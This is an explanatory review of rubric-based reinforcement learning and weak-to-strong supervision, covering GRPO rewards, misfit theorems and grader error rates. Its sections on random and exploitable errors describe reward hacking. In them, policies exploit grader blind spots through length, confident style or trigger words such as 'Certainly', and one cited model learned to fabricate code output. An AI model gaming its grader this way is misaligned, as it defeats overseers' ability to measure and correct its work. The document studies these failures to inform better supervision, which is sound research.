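# Can a weak grader with written expert criteria supervise a stronger model?

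## The question and how a written rubric becomes a training signal

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on open-ended work, such as answering medical questions or drafting a research plan. A second model scores each answer against a written list of criteria, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. A computer can check mathematics and code by comparing an answer with a known solution or running a test, but it can't check advice to a patient this way. Paying experts to read every answer costs too much when a training run produces tens of thousands of them.

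The method attracts interest partly because people may be unable to judge the work of more capable models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of shaping a chatbot's behaviour, rewards the answers that human raters prefer, so it works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model more capable than any person that writes a million lines of complicated code. Its supervisors cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls work like this "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The paper, which is mainly concerned with AI safety research,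 argues that human approval does not show that an answer to such a task is correct.

So a supervisor who could not write the answer, and perhaps could not judge it unaided, has to reward a model that can write it. One proposal is to split the job between experts, who write down in advance what a good answer to a given question contains, and a less capable model, which checks each answer for those things. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, ask that each item be self-contained, so that a person or a model can check it on its own without knowing the field. If the experts can meet that standard, the checker's ignorance of medicine matters much less.

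Another reason for optimism, which doesn't depend on expert criteria, is that judging may be easier than producing. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that writing a good story requires searching a huge space of possible stories, while judging one only requires reducing a finished text to a rank. They say a model has a "generation-verification gap" if the attempt it picks as the best of several of its own is, on average, better than a single attempt. Such a gap could let a model supervise another about as good as itself. It is much less clear that the gap would be enough for a supervisor much weaker than the model it grades, which would have to rely mainly on the expert criteria.

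### From criteria to a reward

The policy is the model being trained. The grader is the model that scores the policy's answers, and papers also call it a judge or a verifier. A rubric is the list of criteria for a prompt, and each criterion has a numerical weight that sets how much it counts. The reward is the answer's final score, a single number. The rubric is privileged information because the grader sees it and the policy does not.

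*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a rubric from a constitution, a fixed set of principles such as honesty or harmlessness that applies to every prompt. A rubric here is usually specific to one question. The survey also stresses that a rubric lets a reader see which items an answer failed, while an ordinary reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) gives an opaque score.

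In each training step, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. Gunjal and colleagues used sixteen answers per prompt, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as the policy and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares the scores within the group, giving answer *i* the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

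where *r* is the reward and *k* the number of answers. (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and some versions, including the one Motwani and colleagues use, leave out the division.) The update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) describes the procedure. Then the next prompts come up. Gunjal and colleagues ran 300 such steps.

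Only score differences within the group affect training. If the grader wrongly adds the same amount to all sixteen answers, the error cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean. Grading errors do damage only when they favour one answer over another to the same question. If all sixteen answers get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, a weakness of GRPO that *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) tries to fix.

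The reward itself is a weighted average of yes-or-no verdicts. For a rubric with criteria 1 to *k*, weights *w* and verdicts *c* (1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0 if it does not),

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) use this version in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. Some criteria describe mistakes and have negative weights, so the denominator sums only the positive weights. An answer that does everything right and makes none of the listed mistakes then scores exactly 1. Gunjal and colleagues print a formula that divides by the sum of all the weights, so a perfect answer can score slightly more than 1 when a rubric contains negative weights.

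### A worked example

Gunjal and colleagues print one rubric from their medical training set in full. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood (metabolic acidosis) should get in the first four hours. It gives his pH, carbon dioxide pressure (PCO2), bicarbonate level (HCO3) and a base deficit of 40, a measure of how much base his blood lacks. The reference answer supplied with the question multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved ions). It then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the whole deficit quickly can do harm. GPT-4o, not a clinician, wrote the rubric from this reference answer.

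The first of two invented answers, the full-dose answer, reads: "This 65 kg man has a pH of 7.05, a PCO2 of 15 and an HCO3 of 5. Base deficit × weight × 0.3 gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give 780 mEq over the first four hours." The second, the cautious answer, reads: "A base deficit of 40 means severe metabolic acidosis, so treat it carefully. Base deficit × weight × 0.3 gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but correct only part of this at first, because rapid overcorrection is itself dangerous. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours."

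| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains that partial correction avoids the dangers of going too fast | 4 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | not met | met |
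| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis that calls for caution | 2 | not met | met |
| Works weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 into the explanation | 3 | met | not met |
| Pitfall: gives the full amount without mentioning the risk of overcorrection | −1 | met | not met |
| Points out of 22 | | 7 | 19 |

The full-dose answer scores 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points, for a reward of 7/22, or about 0.32. The cautious answer's reward is 19/22, or about 0.86. The mean reward of a group containing only these two answers is 0.59, so GRPO would make the cautious answer more likely and the full-dose answer less likely.

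The exact weights make little difference in this example. For their training runs with explicit weights, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers in the table with 1.0 for every essential item, 0.7 for every important one, 0.3 for every optional one and 0.9 for every pitfall. They also reworded the pitfalls so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. With these weights, the two answers score 1.7/5.3 and 4.6/5.3, which is again about 0.32 and 0.87.

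Gunjal and colleagues' baseline gives the grader no rubric and only asks it to rate overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). A grader that knows little about acidosis sees two tidy answers with the same correct arithmetic, and the dangerous one uses more of the patient's data. To rank them correctly, the grader must already know that 780 mEq is too much to give at once, whereas with the rubric it only has to check whether the answer recommends about 150. A whole-number scale is also coarse. Sixteen similar answers may well all get sevens and eights, and the policy can't learn from a tie which answer is better, while the bicarbonate rubric can separate answers in steps of 1/22.

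Gunjal and colleagues tried two designs that fall between the bare score and the checklist. In one, the grader sees the reference answer and gives a rating from 1 to 10. In the other, it sees the whole rubric but still gives one overall rating, and this did best of their rubric methods. A rubric checklist gives the grader both expert information it would otherwise lack and a procedure for checking one item at a time, so comparing a checklist with a bare score doesn't show which of the two helped.

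Training also loses the checklist's detail before it updates the policy. According to *CoCA* (2026), standard methods combine the separate verdicts into one number and spread the credit evenly over every token (word or piece of a word) in the answer. Training would therefore penalise the full-dose answer's correct formula along with its reckless dose.

### Three claims in one question

The question of whether a weak grader with a rubric can supervise a stronger model combines three claims, any one of which can be false while the other two are true.

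The grader has to apply the criteria correctly. The fourth row of the table asks for the calculation and then for a note on the lower dose, but the full-dose answer gives only the calculation. A careless grader sees 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 and marks the criterion as met, which raises the answer's score from 7 points to 10. Marking an unmet criterion as met is false credit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which studied judges without rubrics, argues that false credit does more harm than missed credit, because it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while missed credit only withholds reward from a good answer. The contrast is less sharp under GRPO, because a good answer that loses enough credit falls below the group's average, and the update then makes it less likely.

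The criteria also have to capture what experts value, because even a flawless grader rewards only what is on the list. If the cautious answer also recommended an unrelated and harmful drug, it would still get all 19 points, since no item in the rubric covers that. A more careful author would write a longer rubric, but some of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can act on it but cannot fully put it into words.

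Finally, the policy has to learn the quality the rubric is meant to measure, not just how to score well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the training grader applies it, which is a different target from the quality itself. For instance, a policy might discover that a stock warning about overcorrection earns points on acid-base questions, and start adding it whether or not it fits the case. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to track does not.

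The third claim does not follow from the other two, because a policy can still exploit a grader that is nearly always right and a rubric that is nearly complete. Researchers usually measure a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers. A grader that gives false credit on one criterion in twenty may compare ordinary answers well, but training rewards the policy for finding more answers that fool it. Bowkis and colleagues make the same argument about human reviewers, that optimising for approval concentrates the errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

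A policy can also learn more from a grader than the grader's error rate suggests. Plesner and colleagues compare the grader to a teaching assistant who marks 30% of the homework wrongly, and ask whether a student really learns less from him than from a colleague who marks 10% wrongly. The error rate alone doesn't determine the answer, because errors that fall equally on every answer in a group cancel out.

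### What "weak" means

A weak grader here means one less capable at the task than the policy. Burns and colleagues studied this kind of gap by training GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, several generations older. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap by having the stronger model and its judge each attempt the problems alone. In the pairing with the smallest gap, the stronger model solved 73.7% of a set of programming problems and its judge solved 65.2%. In the pairing with the largest gap, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Neither study used rubrics.

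Other experiments start with a grader as capable as the policy. Motwani and colleagues grade with a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and in one run by Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B grades answers from a policy that started as the same model. If training works, the frozen grader ends up somewhat weaker than the policy.

Often, though, "weak" means weaker than the best grader available, whether or not the grader is weaker than the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini weak because its verdicts matched those of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, against 92% for their strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and this pairing is typical. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash grades Qwen3-4B, a much weaker model. Motwani and colleagues observe that training with rubric rewards often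 relies on a grader larger and stronger than the policy.

*QUBRIC* (2026) argues that how reliably and how finely a grader applies a given rubric may matter more than its general capability, and reports that a grader with 32 billion parameters was competitive with one of 235 billion. This fits the proposal, which needs a grader that is good at checking answers against a list even if it is poor at medicine. But a small grader can still be stronger than the policy it grades, so this result does not yet cover the case that Burns and colleagues worried about, in which the grader is the weaker model. Experiments in which the grader is stronger than the policy are more informative when they fail. If the policy learns to fool a stronger grader, a weaker one with the same rubric will probably be fooled too, whereas a success could be due to either the rubric or the grader's own knowledge.

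## What theory says about learning from a weaker supervisor

A weak grader might be good enough because the rubric supplies the knowledge it lacks. Even if its scores are mediocre, the stronger model might still end up better than the supervision it received, because it already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. Either explanation could hold without the other, since the first depends on what the grader has to do to apply the criteria and the second depends on how the stronger model learns.

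### When checking is easier than answering

In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) ask how anyone can trust a model to grade problems it can't solve. They propose giving the grader privileged information, a term they borrow from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who used it for extra material that helps a learner learn. This information may be a rubric, a worked solution, search results, earlier human ratings or a guideline for one question, such as a reminder that a good omelette recipe mentions adding a splash of cold water. A grader that has the solution to an integral only has to compare the model's answer with it, instead of working out the integral itself.

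For some problems in computer science, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding one, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters to tell correct cycles from incorrect ones. Some did so accurately even though they could not produce a correct cycle for any network in the training or test data.

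Good medical advice has no such short and complete definition. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, and can become easier than checking one. To produce an answer, a model needs only one that works, and it can pick the most conventional. A checker has to judge whatever answer it receives, including borderline ones. Developers use rubrics for open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers, so the general claim that checking is easier is weakest there. A model might write a safe, standard treatment plan but be unable to tell whether an unusual plan from a stronger model is clever or dangerous.

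Measurements on language models are inconclusive. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own answers to hard mathematics problems. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when answering. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if only 30% of an answer's steps were correct, a checker that called every step wrong would judge 70% of them correctly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the gap is robust for factual knowledge, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

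Privileged information, such as an expert's rubric, can make grading easier than generating on tasks where it otherwise would not be. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that reinforcement learning succeeds in fine-tuning because, on some tasks, a grader is much simpler than a good policy. A developer can learn that grader from data, and training then only has to search among the policies that are best under some simple grader. Experts who write a rubric supply much of the grader, so less of it has to be learned.

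Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, deliberately use rubrics to give the grader an advantage over the model being trained. That model learns to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the original model grades them with a rubric that another language model extracted from a published paper. The two start out equally capable, so the grader's advantage must come from the rubric or from checking being generally easier than writing. They add that imperfect scores are acceptable as long as they move training in the right direction.

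A rubric helps the grader more with some criteria than with others. One of Goel and colleagues' rubrics is for a plan to improve the documentation that language models follow when using software tools. It requires the method to be fully automated, which the grader can check by looking for a step where a person intervenes. It also requires the method to avoid overfitting by deciding adaptively when to stop revising. A plan can include a stopping rule that would not work, and a grader needs some experience with such systems to notice. For every criterion, the grader must also say which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks. One guideline is that the plan has no overlooked flaws, but it doesn't list any, so the grader has to know what could go wrong.

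The privileged-information argument works best for criteria that are local, explicit and factual, because the grader can find the relevant passage and check it against the criterion just by reading carefully. One example, from the bicarbonate rubric, is "Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours". By contrast, "The reasoning is sound" requires expert judgment but supplies none of the expert's knowledge, so a grader without that knowledge can only judge whether the reasoning *looks* sound. An expert can often replace a vague criterion with a specific one, such as a requirement that the answer not treat a correlation in survey data as proof of a cause. The rubric then supplies knowledge the grader would otherwise need, but only for mistakes the expert foresaw, and a policy more capable than the expert may well make others.

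Comparisons with human graders fit this account. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds that model and human judges agree closely on items with a stable factual answer and diverge on items that need interpretation. On healthcare questions, the models tended to overlook whether the patient could afford or obtain what the answer recommended, even when the medical advice was right. Narrow criteria still don't remove all error. In tests on research reports and coding work, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds substantial noise in advanced models' verdicts on fine-grained items. Weaker models' verdicts also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, which matters for a proposal that relies on weak graders.

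### How a student can outperform its teacher

Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels can end up more accurate than those labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions it must, and by how much. In their setting a teacher *w* assigns a number to every input, and a student *s* learns to predict the teacher's numbers without ever seeing the true ones, *f*. They measure the distance between two such functions by the average squared difference,

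$$d(g,h) = \mathbb{E}\left[(g(x)-h(x))^2\right]$$

The theorem makes two assumptions about the set *V* of functions that the student can learn. *V* must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. This holds if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network and leaves the rest as pretraining left it. The truth *f* must also lie in *V*, which is called realisability: the student could represent the right answer exactly if someone trained it on correct labels. The theorem needs no assumption about the teacher. If training finds the function in *V* that is closest to the teacher, then

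$$d(s,f) \le d(w,f) - d(s,w)$$

After training, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the remaining disagreement between them, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof is short. Writing *w* − *f* as (*w* − *s*) + (*s* − *f*) and squaring gives

$$d(w,f) = d(s,f) + d(s,w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f-s)(s-w)\right]$$

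so the theorem follows if the last term is not negative. Suppose the student moves a small fraction *t* of the way from *s* towards the truth. Convexity guarantees that the new function, *s* + *t*(*f* − *s*), is still in *V*. It can't be closer to the teacher than *s*, because *s* was already the closest. Its distance from the teacher is

$$d(s,w) + 2t\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f-s)(s-w)\right] + t^2 d(s,f)$$

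and this must be at least *d*(*s*, *w*). Subtracting *d*(*s*, *w*) and dividing by *t* leaves 2𝔼[(*f* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)] + *t* *d*(*s*, *f*) ≥ 0. As *t* shrinks to zero the second term disappears, so the expectation cannot be negative.

The student could have copied the truth exactly, so whatever it failed to copy from the teacher must have been error. For example, if a teacher's essay scores equal the true quality plus an error that depends on something the student's representation does not encode, the student can't reproduce that error and averages it away.

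A stronger student's richer representation makes it more likely that the student can represent the true function, but it also lets the student reproduce more of the teacher's errors. If *V* contains the teacher's own function, the student copies it exactly, their disagreement is zero, and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

Charikar and colleagues tested the relation by having models predict physical properties of molecules in three datasets, and found that the gain closely tracked the disagreement. The exact bound, the teacher's error minus the disagreement, did not always hold. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student's error exceeded the bound for all eight teachers they list, presumably because the truth lay slightly outside what the student could represent. For the best teacher, the bound was 0.90 and the student's error was 1.07.

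A second version of their theorem allows for this by adding a term proportional to √ε, where ε is the error of the best function in *V*, and further terms that shrink as the number of labels grows. If ε is 0.01 and the constant of proportionality is 1, the √ε term is 0.10, which cancels the whole gain in the example above. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models so that the student had the worse representation, the disagreement measured how much accuracy the student lost. So a disagreement of 0.10 indicates a gain only if there is independent reason to think the student is the better model.

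### Limits on the gain

Language models usually predict probabilities, not single numbers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification. It replaces squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and depends on which comes first. The guarantee requires training to minimise the divergence in the opposite direction from standard practice. The paper also relaxes the convexity condition by averaging the outputs of several final layers, which adds an error that vanishes as the number of layers grows. This setup still differs considerably from ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole network.

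Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove limits without assuming convexity or realisability. With error and disagreement both measured by KL divergence, the student's error can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. The student can therefore be much better than the teacher only if it disagrees with the teacher a lot, but training reduces that disagreement. The bound also allows the student to be worse than the teacher. In one experiment, GPT-2-XL learned from the labels of the smallest GPT-2 model, which was 90.95% accurate. With enough passes through the data, the larger model's accuracy fell below its teacher's. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and advise against training too long on weak labels.

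They prove a similar limit for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On a scale where calibration error runs from 0 to 2, the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most

$$2\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$$

where *D* is the disagreement. A disagreement of 0.10 allows a difference of about 0.62, which is hardly a constraint, but at 0.01 the limit is about 0.20. A student that imitates an overconfident teacher closely will end up overconfident too.

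Other theories explain the student's advantage differently. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes work in which the student outperforms the teacher through better regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated solutions), or by keeping difficult features from pretraining that the teacher can't capture. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that such explanations give the student a structural advantage, and asks whether it could outperform the teacher without one. In a linear model where the two have the same capacity and training rule, whether the student keeps more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise depends on how many examples the teacher labels.

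A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of what its student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this for linear students, whose error is a fixed floor plus the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent. In the paper's example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would result if, for example, the floor were 2 and the teacher's error split into parts of 4 and 1. A student that can represent only the smaller part would have an error of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that can represent only the larger part would have an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the teacher's.

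Developers cannot tell from unlabelled data alone, however much they have, whether training on a weak teacher's labels will help or hurt. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs and the same teachers' labels. Training on one teacher's labels lowers the error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other, and only correct labels can distinguish the two. They also show that a modest number of correct labels can be enough. This suggests that experts would still have to grade some answers themselves, however good the written criteria are.

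A bigger obstacle to applying these theorems to rubric training is that the student in all of them imitates the teacher's labels, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning maximises a score. An imitating student benefits when it averages over errors it can't represent, but maximising a score favours the answers that the grader's errors overrate the most. The misfit theorem would apply more naturally to a strong reward model trained to predict a weak grader's scores, but a policy would then maximise that model's output, and the same problem would return.

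### Random and exploitable errors

For a policy that maximises a grader's score, it matters a great deal whether the policy can influence the grader's mistakes. Take a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria and a grader that misses 10% of the criteria an answer meets and gives false credit for 30% of those it does not meet. An answer that meets *m* criteria scores on average

$$0.9\,m + 0.3\,(10-m) = 3 + 0.6\,m$$

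An answer that meets six criteria gets 6.6 points on average and one that meets five gets 6.0, so the better answer still scores higher on average. The constant 3 cancels within a group under GRPO. Each additional criterion met adds an average of 0.6 points, compared with 1 point under a perfect grader.

Individual comparisons are much less reliable than the averages. If the grader errs independently on each criterion, the answer meeting six criteria scores higher than the answer meeting five only 53% of the time. They tie 22% of the time, and the worse answer scores higher 25% of the time. Over thousands of comparisons, the better answer's small advantage adds up.

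Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the same effect for a grader that gives each answer a single right-or-wrong verdict. Everything depends on

$$J = 1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false credit rate}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index and which equals the slope in the ten-criteria example, 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. If *p* is the probability that the policy gives a bad answer to a question, then in their model of GRPO it changes at the rate

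$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is a learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. A positive *J* drives bad answers towards extinction, a *J* of zero teaches nothing, and a negative *J* makes bad answers take over. As long as *J* is positive, a worse grader only makes learning slower. (If *p* is exactly 1, nothing changes, because the policy never produces a good answer to reinforce.) Rad and colleagues flipped rewards at random while training a small model to write Python code, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*.

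Real training runs are finite, so slower learning can still produce a worse final model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, lists results from these experiments at *J* = 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were misses, and 14.6 when most were false credit.

The reassuring part of this theory depends on the grader's errors being random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that is independent of the question and the answer once the true verdict is fixed. A systematic error depends on something in the question or answer, such as a particular word. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Experiments that flip rewards at random can't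 reveal exploitable errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that its controlled tests do not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

Suppose the grader from the ten-criteria example has such a blind spot. When an answer is written in a certain style, perhaps long, confident and full of technical terms, the grader's rate of false credit rises from 30% to 80%. The average score for an answer in that style is then 0.9*m* + 0.8(10 − *m*), or 8 + 0.1*m*.

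| Criteria the answer really meets | Average score in an ordinary style | Average score in the exploiting style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

An answer that meets only three criteria now scores 8.3, more than an ordinary answer that meets eight. The grader's overall error rate on a test set could still look acceptable if few of the test answers used this style.

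Training finds such styles without anyone designing it to. Suppose that fifteen of the sixteen answers in a group are ordinary and meet six criteria, while one is in the exploiting style and meets three. Leaving chance variation aside, the mean of the grader's scores is about 6.7. The exploiting answer is the worst in the group, but it gets an advantage of nearly 4, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, while each of the others gets about −0.26. The update makes the style more likely to appear in the next group, where it again scores above average. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, and the comparison fits well here because the policy's random variation supplies the candidates and the grader's score determines which of them spread.

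Once every answer uses the exploiting style, meeting one more criterion adds only 0.1 points, compared with 0.6 before. Noise then hides nearly all differences in quality, so the policy has little left to learn from, even though its scores are high.

Egashira and colleagues produced this pattern in controlled experiments. They trained small models to add decimal numbers, using a correct checker to which they added one fault at a time. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start its answers with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 64.3%, against 85.6% with a fault-free checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write code and then make up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

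To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a correct checker would give to answers containing it. A common trigger with a positive conditional advantage tends to produce a plateau, since answers containing it are at least decent. If a common trigger's conditional advantage is negative, training reinforces bad answers and performance collapses. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually die out before the policy can exploit them, so a grader can have many blind spots that never matter.

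The initial error rate doesn't predict which of these will happen. In another version, the checker accepted wrong sums that were close to the right one. Accepting them on only one side of the right sum halved the range of accepted wrong answers, but the results were worse, probably because the errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

Systematically rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. This supports the view that accepting wrong answers is more harmful than rejecting correct ones, at least when the model can find a way to avoid the rejections.

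A stronger policy makes these problems worse for a weak grader. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it. A more capable policy can presumably write in more styles. Strong models' mistakes are also harder to spot, even when the models haven't been trained against the grader. In one study Gupta and Joshi survey, a grader working without a reference answer gave false credit to 32% of a weaker model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's, close to the jump in the ten-criteria example.

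Length is an obvious candidate for a style that exploits a rubric. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each item, and model graders tend to favour longer text anyway. Goel and colleagues saw their research plans grow much longer in early training runs, so they set a strict limit on the length of the final plan. Privileged information reduces the bias towards longer answers only a little. Zhou and colleagues calculated that this bias could account for 73% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's grading errors without privileged information and 64% with it. The share that a preference for its own answers could account for didn't fall.

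No theory covers exploitable errors the way Rad and colleagues' theory covers random ones. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field. For now, only training runs that measure how much false credit a grader gives as the policy changes can show how serious the problem is for rubrics. Egashira and colleagues tested one remedy, bringing back the correct checker at regular intervals. Using it once every ten steps largely restored the stalled runs. The collapsed runs recovered only when it graded every second step, which for open-ended work could mean experts grading half of all the answers.

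## Experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In theory, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can learn to avoid the weaker model's mistakes if they are hard for it to reproduce. Researchers test this on tasks with known answers, which they withhold from the strong model during training and later use to score it.

These experiments usually report the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure from Burns and colleagues. It compares three scores on the same test: the weak teacher's score, the strong student's score after training on the teacher's labels, and the score of a second copy of the strong model trained on correct labels, called the ceiling.

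$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 1 means the student reached the ceiling despite the teacher's errors, and a negative PGR means the student scored below its teacher.

The PGR is unreliable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. In one experiment on medical exam questions in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), the teacher scored 25.7%, the student 26.0% and the ceiling 27.6%. The student's 0.3-point gain over the teacher produced a PGR of about 0.18.

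The PGR can also be high because of what the student already knew. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a model that got 43.1% of multiple-choice questions right supplied the training labels for a student with 13 billion parameters. The student scored 73.8% before this training and 74.7% after it, against a ceiling of 81.2%. The PGR was 0.83, but the labels closed only 12% of the distance between the student's starting score and the ceiling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report this 12% as "recovery", which is a stricter measure than the PGR whenever the student starts out ahead of its teacher.

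### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the teacher, on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
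|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two labels, such as positive or negative sentiment | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps |
| Reward modelling | Which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

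Student models nearly always outperformed the weaker models that supplied their labels. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less in chess. Of the three kinds of task, reward modelling is the closest to rubric grading, because its labels record judgements of quality, and it had the worst results.

The students copied some of their teachers' errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to do so.

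To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, let *s* be the student's probability of "yes" and *w* the teacher's. Let *ŝ* be the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if *s* is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The student then minimises

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(s, w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(s, \hat{s})$$

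where CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for predicting a probability that differs from the target, and α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Minimising this sum is the same as aiming at a blend of the two targets. Suppose the teacher puts 0.7 on "yes" and the student 0.2. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.7 and so towards changing its answer. With α at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, and the student can go on answering "no".

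This confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, probably because it reinforces the student's own predictions. That helps only if the student is usually right when its predictions differ from the teacher's labels.

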